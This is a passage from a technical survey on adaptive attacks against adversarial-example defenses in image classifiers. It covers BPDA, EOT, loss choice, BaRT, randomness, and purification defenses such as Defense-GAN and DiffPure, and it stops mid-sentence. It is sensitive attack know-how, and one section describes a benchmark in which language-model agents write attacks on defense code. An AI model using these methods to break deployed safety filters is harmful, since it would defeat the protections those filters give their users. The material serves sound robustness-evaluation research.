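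Tramèr's group backpropagated through all 15 blends and chose new pictures at every step. This reduced the defended network's accuracy under attack from the reported figure of roughly 57% to 43.9%. The same network without the defense kept 42.5%, so the blending added only 1.4 percentage points. The attack needed no separate EOT loop because the defense already averages over 15 draws, which means its gradient is averaged over them too.

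Some defenses that look non-differentiable are differentiable. Bafna and colleagues (2018) defended against attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, using compression much like JPEG that keeps only the strongest wave patterns in the picture. They tested the defense only with adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a digit differently. Every operation in the defense has a usable derivative, and Tramèr and colleagues needed neither BPDA nor EOT to break it. Their attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

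BPDA is also poorly suited to some functions. In Turning a Weakness into a Strength, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to detect adversarial examples with two checks. The prediction must stay stable when the detector adds random noise, and a gradient attack starting from the picture must be able to change the label within a limited number of steps. The second check catches pictures that the classifier is too sure about. To test the detector, Hu's group summed four loss terms and used BPDA for the two that were non-differentiable. In such a sum, one term can easily dominate while the others barely change.

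Tramèr's group avoided differentiating the detector at all:

1. Run PGD until the classifier is very confident in a wrong label, which gives a picture x′.
2. Consider the blends αx′ + (1 − α)x on the straight line between x′ and the original x.
3. If a blend is stable under noise but too hard to change, move toward x. If it is easy to change but unstable, move back toward x′.
4. Halve the interval each time until a blend passes both checks, and start again with a new x′ if a blend fails both.

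This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA suits functions that are already almost differentiable and is not a general-purpose optimization method. An attack's step count, for example, is a whole number produced by a loop, and no obvious smooth function approximates it.

### The attacker's choice of loss

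In several of the thirteen cases, the original attack computed a correct gradient of the wrong loss. Another defense by Pang and colleagues (2020) trains a network to place its output near a fixed point, or center, for each class. The classifier picks the class with the nearest center. The original attack converted the distances into probabilities and maximized the cross-entropy, which left accuracy at 24% on CIFAR-10. The best score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so softmax saturated, as it had for the binary networks. Rescaling the scores lowered accuracy only to 18%. When Tramèr's group instead minimized the distance to the center of each wrong class in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

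A detector called The Odds Are Odd (Roth and colleagues, 2019) is a clearer case, because its creators did use EOT. The detector compares the classifier's scores with and without random noise. If y is the predicted class and i is any other class, it computes

E[z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)ᵧ] + (z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ)

where δ is the noise and E the average over draws. It rejects the picture if the result is too large for any i. Suppose class y leads by 10 points on an ordinary picture and by 9 with noise. The result is −9 + 10 = 1. PGD makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, so that label might lead by 40 points, and by 25 with noise, which gives 15. An attack that stops just past the boundary might produce a lead of only 0.5, but noise then puts the correct class 6 points ahead, which gives 6.5. The detector can reject both.

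Combining EOT with PGD makes the wrong label more stable under noise. It does nothing about the excessive confidence, so most of the examples still failed the test. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They chose an ordinary picture xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

which gives the adversarial example the scores of an ordinary picture. The classifier was always wrong, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Adding EOT to this new loss reduced detection to 0%. Roth's group had claimed to detect 71.4%. The averaging worked once the attacker was averaging the right quantity.

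Tramèr's group calls a loss consistent if raising it always makes the attack stronger. The original attack on a defense by Yin and colleagues (2020) used a loss that was not consistent. The defense trains one detector for each class, and in one version the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes, so an attacker could raise the loss indefinitely by raising all the scores equally, without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues, who had expected the defense to survive, targeted one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above the rest. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, even though the defense has no random or non-differentiable step.

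The summary of the thirteen attacks lists the choice or consistency of the loss as a factor in seven. ME-Net is the only defense whose final attack combined BPDA with EOT. Other failures had more ordinary causes. The claimed accuracy of an ensemble of networks trained to disagree fell from 48% to 26% when the attackers tripled the step size, and to 10% when they also ran 250 iterations instead of 10. Restarts and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

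*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, and it asks other researchers not to reuse its attacks as templates, because someone can always build a weak defense that stops any one known attack. It recommends starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defense and adding a component only when the simpler attack fails, since each addition can introduce errors. The evidence for this advice is good, but it comes from people unusually skilled at attacking defenses, so it doesn't show how reliably other evaluators would succeed by following it.

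### Defenses designed against BPDA and EOT

Some defenders accepted that BPDA and EOT had broken earlier transformations and looked for ones that would resist both. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) run PGD on each input before classifying it. They attack a second, simpler network, pushing the picture toward the class to which that network assigns the lowest probability. The search starts from a random point and may change each pixel by up to 0.2, compared with the attacker's limit of 0.031. They then train the main classifier on the resulting pictures.

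They rely on several properties of this process:

- The random starting point changes the result on every run, so an attacker needs EOT.
- Each step contains the sign function and a projection, neither of which has a useful derivative everywhere.
- The steps follow one another, so errors in an approximate gradient accumulate.
- A tiny change to the input often leads to the same result and a slightly larger one to a completely different result. Estimating the derivative from small differences therefore gives values that are either zero or enormous.

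Xiao and Zheng tested the defense with BPDA, replacing the sign and the projection with smooth functions at every step. The attack succeeded when the defense ran one or two steps and almost always failed when it ran more than four. They interpret this as robustness, but the attack would also fail if plenty of adversarial examples existed and the long chain of surrogates had spoiled the gradient. Attacks on repeated JPEG compression had failed in this way. An independent test would have to include shorter surrogates, such as the identity for the whole process, averaged over many starting points.

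Some of the robustness could be genuine, since the main classifier learns from very noisy pictures and might become more robust, as ME-Net's classifier did. Attacking that classifier without the transformation would help separate the effect of training from that of the transformation.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, turn the idea into a recipe. They require four properties of a preprocessing function g:

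1. It does not change the classifier's predictions on ordinary pictures.
2. Its output differs greatly from its input, so g(x) is not close to x.
3. It is random.
4. It is non-differentiable.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the first three defeat BPDA and the fourth defeats EOT. Both of their defenses begin with a form of compression called feature distillation. One adds the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, and the other randomly drops and displaces pixels over a grid. They report that an attack combining BPDA with EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time after 10,000 rounds.

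The second property blocks only one surrogate, the identity. An easily differentiated change, such as padding, can make a picture differ greatly from its original. An attacker can differentiate the resizing and padding exactly and replace only the compression with the identity, as with a random crop followed by JPEG. The attack that Qiu and colleagues analyze instead replaces all of g with the identity, and ten thousand rounds would not correct the resulting mismatch between gradients and pixels.

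The fourth property does not stop EOT either, because the attacker can put BPDA inside the averaging loop, as Athalye and colleagues did for quilting. The 7% figure also covers only targeted attacks. Qiu and colleagues say that untargeted attacks "can be mitigated in the same way", but untargeted attacks are easier to carry out.

These objections show that the arguments for both defenses are incomplete, but they don't show that either defense fails. Neither was among the thirteen that Tramèr's group attacked, and neither appears in the large collection of defenses that some of the same researchers assembled in 2025.

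### Automating the attack

If every defense needs its own attack, a few experts cannot keep up with all the new papers. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs several different attacks that need no manual tuning. For randomized defenses, it has a separate mode that averages gradients, as EOT does. Whoever runs it must still supply a usable gradient, and its losses are fixed in advance. Croce and Hein had tested four of the thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack only partially succeeded on two defenses that their own attacks broke completely, and that it cannot be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples.

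RobustBench, which publicly ranks defenses using AutoAttack, handles the problem by restricting which models it admits. It is meant for deterministic models with nonzero gradients and no optimization loop at test time. These restrictions make the rankings more trustworthy, but they exclude most defenses that need to be evaluated with BPDA or EOT.

Language models can also read a defense's code and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models can do this unaided. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defenses with public code and managed to run 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which reimplements published ideas in short, clear programs. An agent (a language model that can run code and revise its work) receives the defense's code and 1,000 images. It succeeds if it lowers accuracy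 to less than half the accuracy without an attack.

The agents first get the defense to run, then make it differentiable, then try a one-step attack, and finally extend that attack to PGD. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations passed each stage.

| Stage | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense runs | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| Usable derivative | 22 | 14 | 9 |
| One-step attack works | 13 | 9 | 6 |
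| PGD works | 11 | 3 | 5 |

The best agent failed on the most defenses at the first stage, before it needed gradients. Old software was a common obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow. BPDA would have helped at the next two stages. When the agent could run a defense but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable component. In one case, the agent wrote its own backward pass that returned the sum of the input pixels as the gradient, which had the form of a surrogate but was unrelated to the defense. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

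Compared with human attackers, the agents had uneven results. One agent reduced the accuracy of a Mixup Inference implementation from 93.4% to 1.9%. Tramèr's group had reduced the accuracy of Turning a Weakness into a Strength to 0%, but the best agent only lowered it from 49.1% to 36.4%. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published in 2024, combines predictions at several scales. Researchers broke it with a tailored attack later that year, but the agents only lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have simplified some defenses or run them with poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defense is broken.

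A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the course exercises, and several agents together broke 37% and 87%. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures probably don't reflect what current agents can do. The gap between the two sets suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with untidy research code. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defenses in training, but this seems to have helped little, since success did not improve significantly even when Carlini's group gave the agents the relevant attack paper.

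## The Barrage of Random Transforms: poor approximations and noisy averages

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) responded to attacks that average over one random transformation by using many at once. Raff and colleagues tested the defense with both BPDA and EOT and still reported a 24-fold gain in robust accuracy. Three years later, another group found that the surrogates in that test were inaccurate and that plain EOT was too noisy for this kind of defense.

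### Ten transformations in a row

The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) has a pool of 25 image transformations, including JPEG compression, added noise, blurring, cropping, color shifts and a swirl that twists the picture. For each picture, the defense chooses up to ten at random, draws a random strength for each, and applies them in random order before a ResNet-50 classifies the result. Ten transformations can be applied in about 3.6 million different orders, not counting the variation in strength.

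NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article about the work, explains that the researchers could defeat every transformation on its own. They hoped that no single small perturbation would survive all the combinations. These are their results on ImageNet:

| Network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78% | 0.7% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
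| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, five transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, ten transformations | 65% | 36% |

The 24-fold gain is 36% divided by 1.5%. It is so large mainly because the adversarially trained network hardly withstood the attack. Targeted attacks on the ten-transformation version never succeeded.

The attack behind these figures was unusually thorough for 2019. Raff's group trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, used these networks as BPDA surrogates, and averaged the gradient over 40 random draws per step. The attacks together took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a server with several graphics processors. NVIDIA counts this computing time in the defense's favor, but Athalye and colleagues had already rejected that argument in 2018.

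### Surrogates that did worse than the identity

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. Raff's group helped with details but could not release its code or weights, and the rebuilt version omits a few transformations. The results are therefore more direct evidence about the attack method than about the original model.

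Sitawarin and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD with EOT at a budget of 16/255 and varied only the backward pass. "Exact" in this table means the attack differentiated every transformation that has a usable derivative and used learned surrogates for the rest.

| Version of BaRT | No attack | Learned surrogates | Identity | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| Differentiable transformations only | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

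The learned surrogates took the most work to build and gave the weakest attack. They made the second version of the defense look two and a half times as robust as it was, even though the attacker could have differentiated every transformation in it directly.

To build a surrogate s for a transformation t, Raff's group trained a network to minimize the average of

‖s(x; θ) − t(x; θ)‖₂

where θ stands for the random values in the draw. The network receives θ as an extra input, so it can imitate the particular crop or swirl that the forward pass used. NVIDIA justifies the method by arguing that if two functions have nearly equal values, their gradients should be nearly equal too. That does not follow. The function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. BPDA uses only the surrogate's derivatives,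 so this training controls the quantity that the attack doesn't need.

Even the output values were only roughly right. The rebuilt surrogates all had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but that allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which is larger than the attacker's entire perturbation budget of 0.063.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor fit, including the network's narrow field of view. Each of its six convolutional layers combines a pixel only with its near neighbors. Five layers reach two pixels in every direction and one reaches a single pixel, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels within 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 positions, in images 224 pixels wide. If a crop removes 40 pixels from the left edge, the new corner pixel comes from outside the surrogate's range, and more training cannot correct this. Even for transformations within range, training may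 have stopped at a poor solution.

The surrogates were also trained only on untransformed pictures. During an attack, however, the surrogate for the seventh transformation in a sequence has to work on a picture that six others have already blurred, recolored or swirled.

Finally, errors compound, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all ten steps. Suppose each surrogate independently reverses the sign of a pixel's gradient 5% of the time. After ten surrogates, the sign is right only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the identity as the surrogate avoids this compounding, since ten identities in a row are still the identity. It ignores every crop and swirl, but it passes the classifier's gradient back unchanged, which may be why it beat the trained networks.

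Sitawarin's group advises defenders to use only differentiable transformations, because evaluators can then use exact gradients and the defender can add adversarial training. In these results, a defender loses little by following this advice, since the four non-differentiable transformations in the full version made almost no difference to robust accuracy when the attack used the best available gradients.

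### How noise slows an attack

An attack with exact gradients left about 26% accuracy after 40 steps, but a better choice of transformations might have made a stronger defense. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore used an automated search to tune the strengths and probabilities of 33 differentiable transformations. Each trial trained a network and attacked it, which took almost an hour on Imagenette. The final Imagenette version applies 14 transformations in sequence, drawn from 18 types, to each of 20 copies of the picture, and averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. Its accuracy was 89.0% without an attack, and PGD with EOT and exact gradients reduced this only to 70.8%.

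They suspected that the gradient estimates had become too noisy, and they explain the effect with a standard result about stochastic optimization. Let σ² be a limit on the average squared distance between the gradient from a random sample and the true average gradient. After T steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to

1/T + σ/√T

The first term is the ordinary error from searching in small steps, and ten times as many steps reduce it to a tenth. The second comes from the noise and shrinks much more slowly. Ignoring the constants, with σ = 1, a hundred steps give 0.01 for the first term and 0.1 for the second. The attacker needs 10,000 steps to bring the second term down to 0.01.

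Averaging n independent draws at each step replaces σ with σ/√n, so the second term becomes σ/√(nT). This term depends only on the total number of draws, nT, so quadrupling the draws per step reduces it as much as quadrupling the number of steps.

This result is only a guide, because it assumes a smooth, convex problem and a suitable step size, and a neural network's loss is not convex. PGD also takes the sign of the averaged gradient, so with too few draws it can move a pixel the wrong way on average, as in the earlier example with lopsided derivatives.

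The gradients in this defense were very noisy. Sitawarin's group measured the variance of the gradient's signs, each +1 or −1. Signs chosen by a fair coin toss would have a variance of 1, and plain EOT's signs had a variance of 0.97. If every pixel behaved alike, a single draw would agree with the majority sign only about 59% of the time.

### Averaging losses or averaging outputs

Part of the noise comes from the quantity that EOT averages. The original form of EOT averages the losses from separate draws, whereas the defense averages the classifier's outputs over several draws and makes one prediction from the average. An attacker can also average the outputs first, using either the probabilities or the scores before softmax, and then compute the loss of the average.

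To see how much this matters, suppose there are two classes and two random draws. On draw A, the correct class leads by 4 points, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.982. On draw B, it trails by 2 points, which gives 0.119. The average probability is 0.551, so the defense still gives the right answer and the attacker must lower the average further. The table shows the cross-entropy loss and how fast it rises per point the attacker takes off the correct class's lead.

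| Quantity to maximize | Loss | Gain per point on A | Gain per point on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two losses | 1.07 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Loss of the average probability | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| Loss of the average scores | 0.31 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

Averaging the losses puts 98% of the weight on draw B, which the classifier already gets wrong. Draw A has almost no influence because its loss has saturated. At the next step the transformations are new, and whichever draw is easiest to attack gets most of the weight, which probably adds to the variation between steps. Averaging the scores first gives both draws equal weight.

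Sitawarin and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with a linear loss, the highest average score among the wrong classes minus the average score of the correct class. In the example, reducing the correct class's lead by one point in either draw raises this loss by 0.5, however confident the classifier is. The linear loss had the lowest gradient variance of the losses they compared. After 800 steps with ten draws per step, it reduced accuracy to 58.3%, compared with 71.7% for the average of losses.

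Papers use the name EOT for different objectives. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which evaluates a defense that cleans images at random, defines the EOT attack's objective as the loss of the averaged scores. Two evaluations that report "EOT with 20 samples" may therefore have used attacks of quite different strength.

### The improved attack

The new attack on the tuned defense combines the linear loss with changes that make the gradients more consistent from draw to draw and from step to step:

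1. Choose one random order of transformations for this step and draw ten sets of random strengths for it.
2. Apply the ten resulting transformations to the current picture, run the classifier on each result, and average the scores.
3. Compute the linear loss and backpropagate, giving extra weight to the network's skip connections.
4. Take the sign of the gradient and add it to several running totals.
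5. Move the picture by the average of these totals and keep it within the budget.

Sharing one order across the ten draws makes each estimate slightly biased, because the attacker ignores all the other orders for that step. But the ten gradients then agree more, with the variance of their signs falling from 0.97 to 0.94. The bias also changes from step to step, because each step uses a new order.

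In a ResNet, a skip connection adds each block's input to a correction, so the block outputs x + r(x) and its derivative is 1 + r′(x). The skip gradient method, which Wu and colleagues published in 2020, uses 1 + 0.5 · r′(x) instead. Like BPDA, it changes only the backward pass. Across many blocks, this strongly favors the path that bypasses the corrections. They developed the method to make adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. It helps here because a random defense resembles a large collection of networks, and the attacker wants a perturbation found on a few of them to work on the rest.

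The running totals are a form of momentum. An attacker with momentum keeps a velocity v and updates it by

v ← μv + sign(gradient)

so that older gradients fade gradually. With μ = 0.9 the velocity reflects roughly the last ten steps, and with μ = 0.99 roughly the last hundred. Noise that changes from step to step partly cancels, while any consistent direction builds up. Momentum therefore averages over many more draws without extra computation, although the older gradients come from slightly outdated pictures. The best μ varied from one setup to another, so Sitawarin's group used aggregated momentum, which keeps several velocities with different values of μ and averages them. Six velocities worked well, and any number from four upward gave about the same result.

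| Attack on the tuned Imagenette defense | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain EOT | 70.8% |
| Plain EOT with one shared order per step | 51.4% |
| Linear loss and skip gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Aggregated momentum without the new loss | 23% |
| Everything together | 6.3% |

Momentum seems to have contributed most. The effect of the loss and the skip gradients is harder to judge, because the attack in the third row also used a shared order. If the runs were equally long, those two changes added almost nothing without momentum, but with it they lowered accuracy from 23% to 6.3%.

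The full barrage kept 6.3% accuracy under attack, so it was no stronger than its best component, the noise transformations, which kept 8.4% when used alone. The attack on the noise-only defense ran for just 200 steps and would probably have done better with more time. Raff's group had hoped that many weak defenses would add up to a strong one, but the tuned version gives no sign of this on Imagenette.

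AutoAttack did very badly, leaving accuracy at 85.5% with ten draws per gradient. Its attacks usually stop as soon as the classifier makes one mistake, which saves time on a fixed network. On a random one, they often keep an image that fooled the classifier on only one random draw. Even when Sitawarin's group counted a mistake at any point during the attack as a success, accuracy was 77.3%. AutoAttack's mode for randomized defenses, with 20 draws, left accuracy at 88.6%, barely below the 89.0% without an attack.

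The results were much less dramatic on CIFAR-10, where accuracy without an attack was 81.1%. At a budget of 8/255, plain EOT reduced it to 33.8% and the improved attack to 29.9%, while AutoAttack left 61.1%. Plain EOT was presumably already following a fairly good gradient on these small images, so reducing the noise gained little. Some of the remaining accuracy may be real robustness, but two adversarially trained networks without randomness kept more, at 45.3% and 46.9%.

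Combining the random transformations with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. The attack used in training was again too weak. It ran for 50 steps, already five times the usual number, but the improved attack needed more than a thousand before its results leveled off.

### How many samples are enough

An evaluator can increase the number of draws per step until robust accuracy stops falling. Wang and colleagues used ten draws in their 2019 tests because more brought no significant gain. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a large improvement from one draw to five but only a marginal one from five to ten, so it uses five to save time.

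Five can also be far too few. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put four small trained filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and apply one of them, chosen at random, to each picture. They train the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which should leave an attacker's average with little useful signal. Their main adaptive attacks use 40 steps and five draws per step. They also tested more draws on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with an accuracy of 80.5% on unattacked pictures:

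| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At a budget of 4/255, increasing the number of draws from five to 20 removed a third of the apparent robustness, and the final increase from 10 to 20 still lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points. The main results used five draws, so they overstate the defense's robustness.

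With only four filters, an attacker can run the picture through each one once instead of sampling. This gives the exact average gradient if the defense chooses all four equally often, and it takes four passes instead of five. The chance that random draws include all four filters is only 23% with five draws, but 78% with ten and 99% with 20. This increase may explain much of the improvement in the table.

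Guesmi and Shafique support the defense with a theorem about a perturbation made on one filter and tested on the others, but an EOT attacker uses all the filters. Diverging gradients slow this attacker down but still leave a direction that raises all the losses. Even if the four gradients were equally long and perpendicular to each other, a small step along their average would raise all four losses, each half as fast as a step of the same length along its own gradient.

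Their tests for gradient masking don't settle the matter either. They compared the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss and found close agreement, but used the same random choices for each pair of measurements. This confirms that the derivative is right for those draws, but not that five draws represent the average. They also plotted the loss around a picture, averaging 128 draws at each point, and found a smooth, nearly flat slope. An attacker who averaged as many draws could presumably use that slope.

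Adding BPDA weakened the attack. On ViT-B/16, accuracy was 56.7% under EOT alone and 64.2% under EOT with BPDA, which replaced the filters' derivatives with the identity. The filters are differentiable, so the substitution only discarded information. Only the lower figure bears on the defense's robustness.

The number of draws an attack needs varies by defense, and depends more on how much the gradients of the possible outcomes differ than on how many outcomes there are. In the same experiments, PGD with BPDA and five draws per step reduced the accuracy of four networks with a five-transformation version of BaRT to between 5% and 11%.

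A flat curve can also be misleading. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the number of draws in 200-step attacks on their tuned defense:

| Attack | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EOT | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Linear loss | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| Linear loss and skip gradients | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

An evaluator with only the first row would have concluded that five draws were enough and that the defense kept about 75% accuracy. The best attack later reduced accuracy to 6.3%. The small rise at 20 draws is probably chance, since two runs of plain EOT with identical settings differed by about one percentage point. More draws gave a better estimate of the average loss, but optimizing that average was not an effective way to fool the defense.

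So the sample count needs testing together with the loss, the optimizer and the number of steps. Short tests can also mislead. A momentum method from earlier work on transfer attacks was the best addition to the linear loss after 50 steps and one of the worst after 800. In a talk about *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin recommended at least a few thousand steps. An evaluator can also measure the noise by checking how often the signs of single-draw gradients match those of the average. Agreement close to 50% means the attack is moving almost at random, regardless of its accuracy curve.

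### What counts as breaking a random defense

Unlike a fixed classifier, a random one may misclassify the same picture on some runs but not others, so its robust accuracy depends on the rule the evaluator uses to count an attack as successful. The table gives the chance that each of three perturbations passes different tests over ten independent runs.

| Share of runs that the perturbation fools | At least one of ten | At least six of ten | All ten |
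|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if it fooled the defense in all ten runs, which made their complete success hard to dispute. The same rule would make a defense that survives look stronger than it is. Sitawarin's group generated each adversarial example once, ran the defense on it ten times, and averaged the accuracy. This average suits an attacker who gets one attempt, and it matches what EOT optimizes.

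Many real attackers can try more than once. For example, someone can submit a banned picture to a website repeatedly, and one mistake by the filter may be enough. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, this falls to 37% after 100 attempts. A classifier that reuses the same random values every time gives the same answer on every attempt, so resubmitting the picture doesn't help the attacker.

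One experiment tested randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, against an attacker who only resubmitted the same picture. The experiment used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped their classifications into votes. The random version's accuracy fell with every extra attempt, even with 100 copies per vote, while the accuracy of a version with fixed noise did not change.

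An attacker who knows the fixed noise values can fit a perturbation to them, which is easier than finding one that works on most random draws. This experiment does not measure that advantage, so Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against fixed-noise and random-noise versions of three defenses. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five noisy copies. A defense that uses an energy-based model to clean noisy pictures was almost equally robust in both versions.

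The third defense, DiffPure, cleans pictures with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the fresh-noise result. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, not the randomness. The gap of 21 percentage points between fresh and fixed noise may exist because perturbations fitted to one noise pattern fail on others, in which case randomness gives real protection against an attacker with a single attempt. Or the attack, which came from AutoAttack, may have worked poorly against the noise, as AutoAttack did on Imagenette.

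An attack should suit the way an evaluation counts successes. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that one success in several attempts may be the more realistic standard in some settings, but point out that EOT is not the best attack for it. An attacker who needs only one success has no reason to raise the average loss, and might do better with a perturbation that works extremely well on a few draws. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* also finds that the usual PGD-based attacks have shortcomings against defenses that choose among a handful of networks, and proposes an attack designed for them.

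## Purification by generative models, from PixelDefend to diffusion

DiffPure, the diffusion defense in the fixed-noise experiment, is one of many defenses that purify their input. A purifier passes each picture through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Its designers assume that an adversarial perturbation makes a picture slightly unrealistic, so making the picture more realistic should remove the perturbation. Two of the defenses Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 were purifiers, and one of these was the only defense they broke just partially.

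### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues built PixelDefend around a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. To approximate the most probable image close to the input, the defense goes through the pixels in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

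The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks on the whole system on the grounds that they would take too much computation and the gradient would vanish. Each pixel's replacement depends on the earlier ones, so an attacker would have to backpropagate through one run of the PixelCNN after another.

BPDA avoids that calculation. Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend forward and approximated the derivative of the whole procedure. They don't name the surrogate, but the identity function is the natural choice because PixelDefend keeps every pixel close to its original value. Accuracy fell to 9%, though this figure strictly applies to a close copy of the defense, since they used PixelCNN++, a successor to PixelCNN for which they had a trained model. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

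### Defense-GAN and reparameterization

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z, called a code, into a picture. For each input x, the defense looks for the code whose picture is closest to x and classifies that picture:

f(G(z*)), where z* minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖

The search runs gradient descent from several random codes. Samangouei's group tested the defense on MNIST by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the C&W attack fooled the weakest version of the defense only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%, which is one of the usual warning signs that a defense is obstructing gradients.

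Reparameterization lets an attacker avoid differentiating through a defense's search. Suppose a defense moves every point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. An attacker who searches over all points has to differentiate that step. To avoid this, the attacker can search over an angle z and submit the point (cos z, sin z), which the defense leaves unchanged because it is already on the circle. In general, for a defense g, the attacker needs a differentiable function h for which g(h(z)) = h(z). The classifier's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), which the attacker can differentiate without differentiating g.

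For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself. Athalye and his co-authors started from the code closest to the original digit and solved

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the digit close to the original. The second is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c balances the two. Attacking each digit took 50,000 steps but less than a minute, because each step differentiates through the generator only once.

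Every attack succeeded, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense. These figures are ℓ2 distances divided by 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. The undivided distances are about 2.1 and 1.45, equivalent to turning about four and two pixels from black to white. Even a perfect projection onto the generator's images would therefore have made the attack only slightly harder.

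The real Defense-GAN resisted these examples because its projection is imperfect. Even if the submitted digit is exactly G(z) for some code z, a search from random starting codes usually ends at a different code and a slightly different digit. The attack had kept the distortion as small as possible, so this difference could restore the correct label. The same thing probably happened with the C&W examples against random resizing.

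Athalye's group then attacked the real defense with BPDA, replacing the derivative of the whole search as they had for PixelDefend. This reduced accuracy to 55%, with a normalized distortion of up to 0.0051 for the successful attacks, or about 4.0 in ordinary ℓ2 distance. The remaining accuracy doesn't support the principle behind the defense, because a more accurate search would bring Defense-GAN closer to the ideal projector, which the reparameterized attack defeated every time.

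### How diffusion purification works

Later purifiers used models that estimate a direction of improvement. The score of a picture is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the pixels, so it points toward more probable pictures. ADP, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2021, adds random noise to the input and then takes up to eight steps of the form

x ← x + η · s(x)

where s is a network trained to estimate the score and η is the step size. The energy-based defense in *Stochastic Security*, by Hill and colleagues, also moves the picture toward higher probability, but over a long run of steps with fresh noise at each one.

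DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures at many noise levels. It works as follows:

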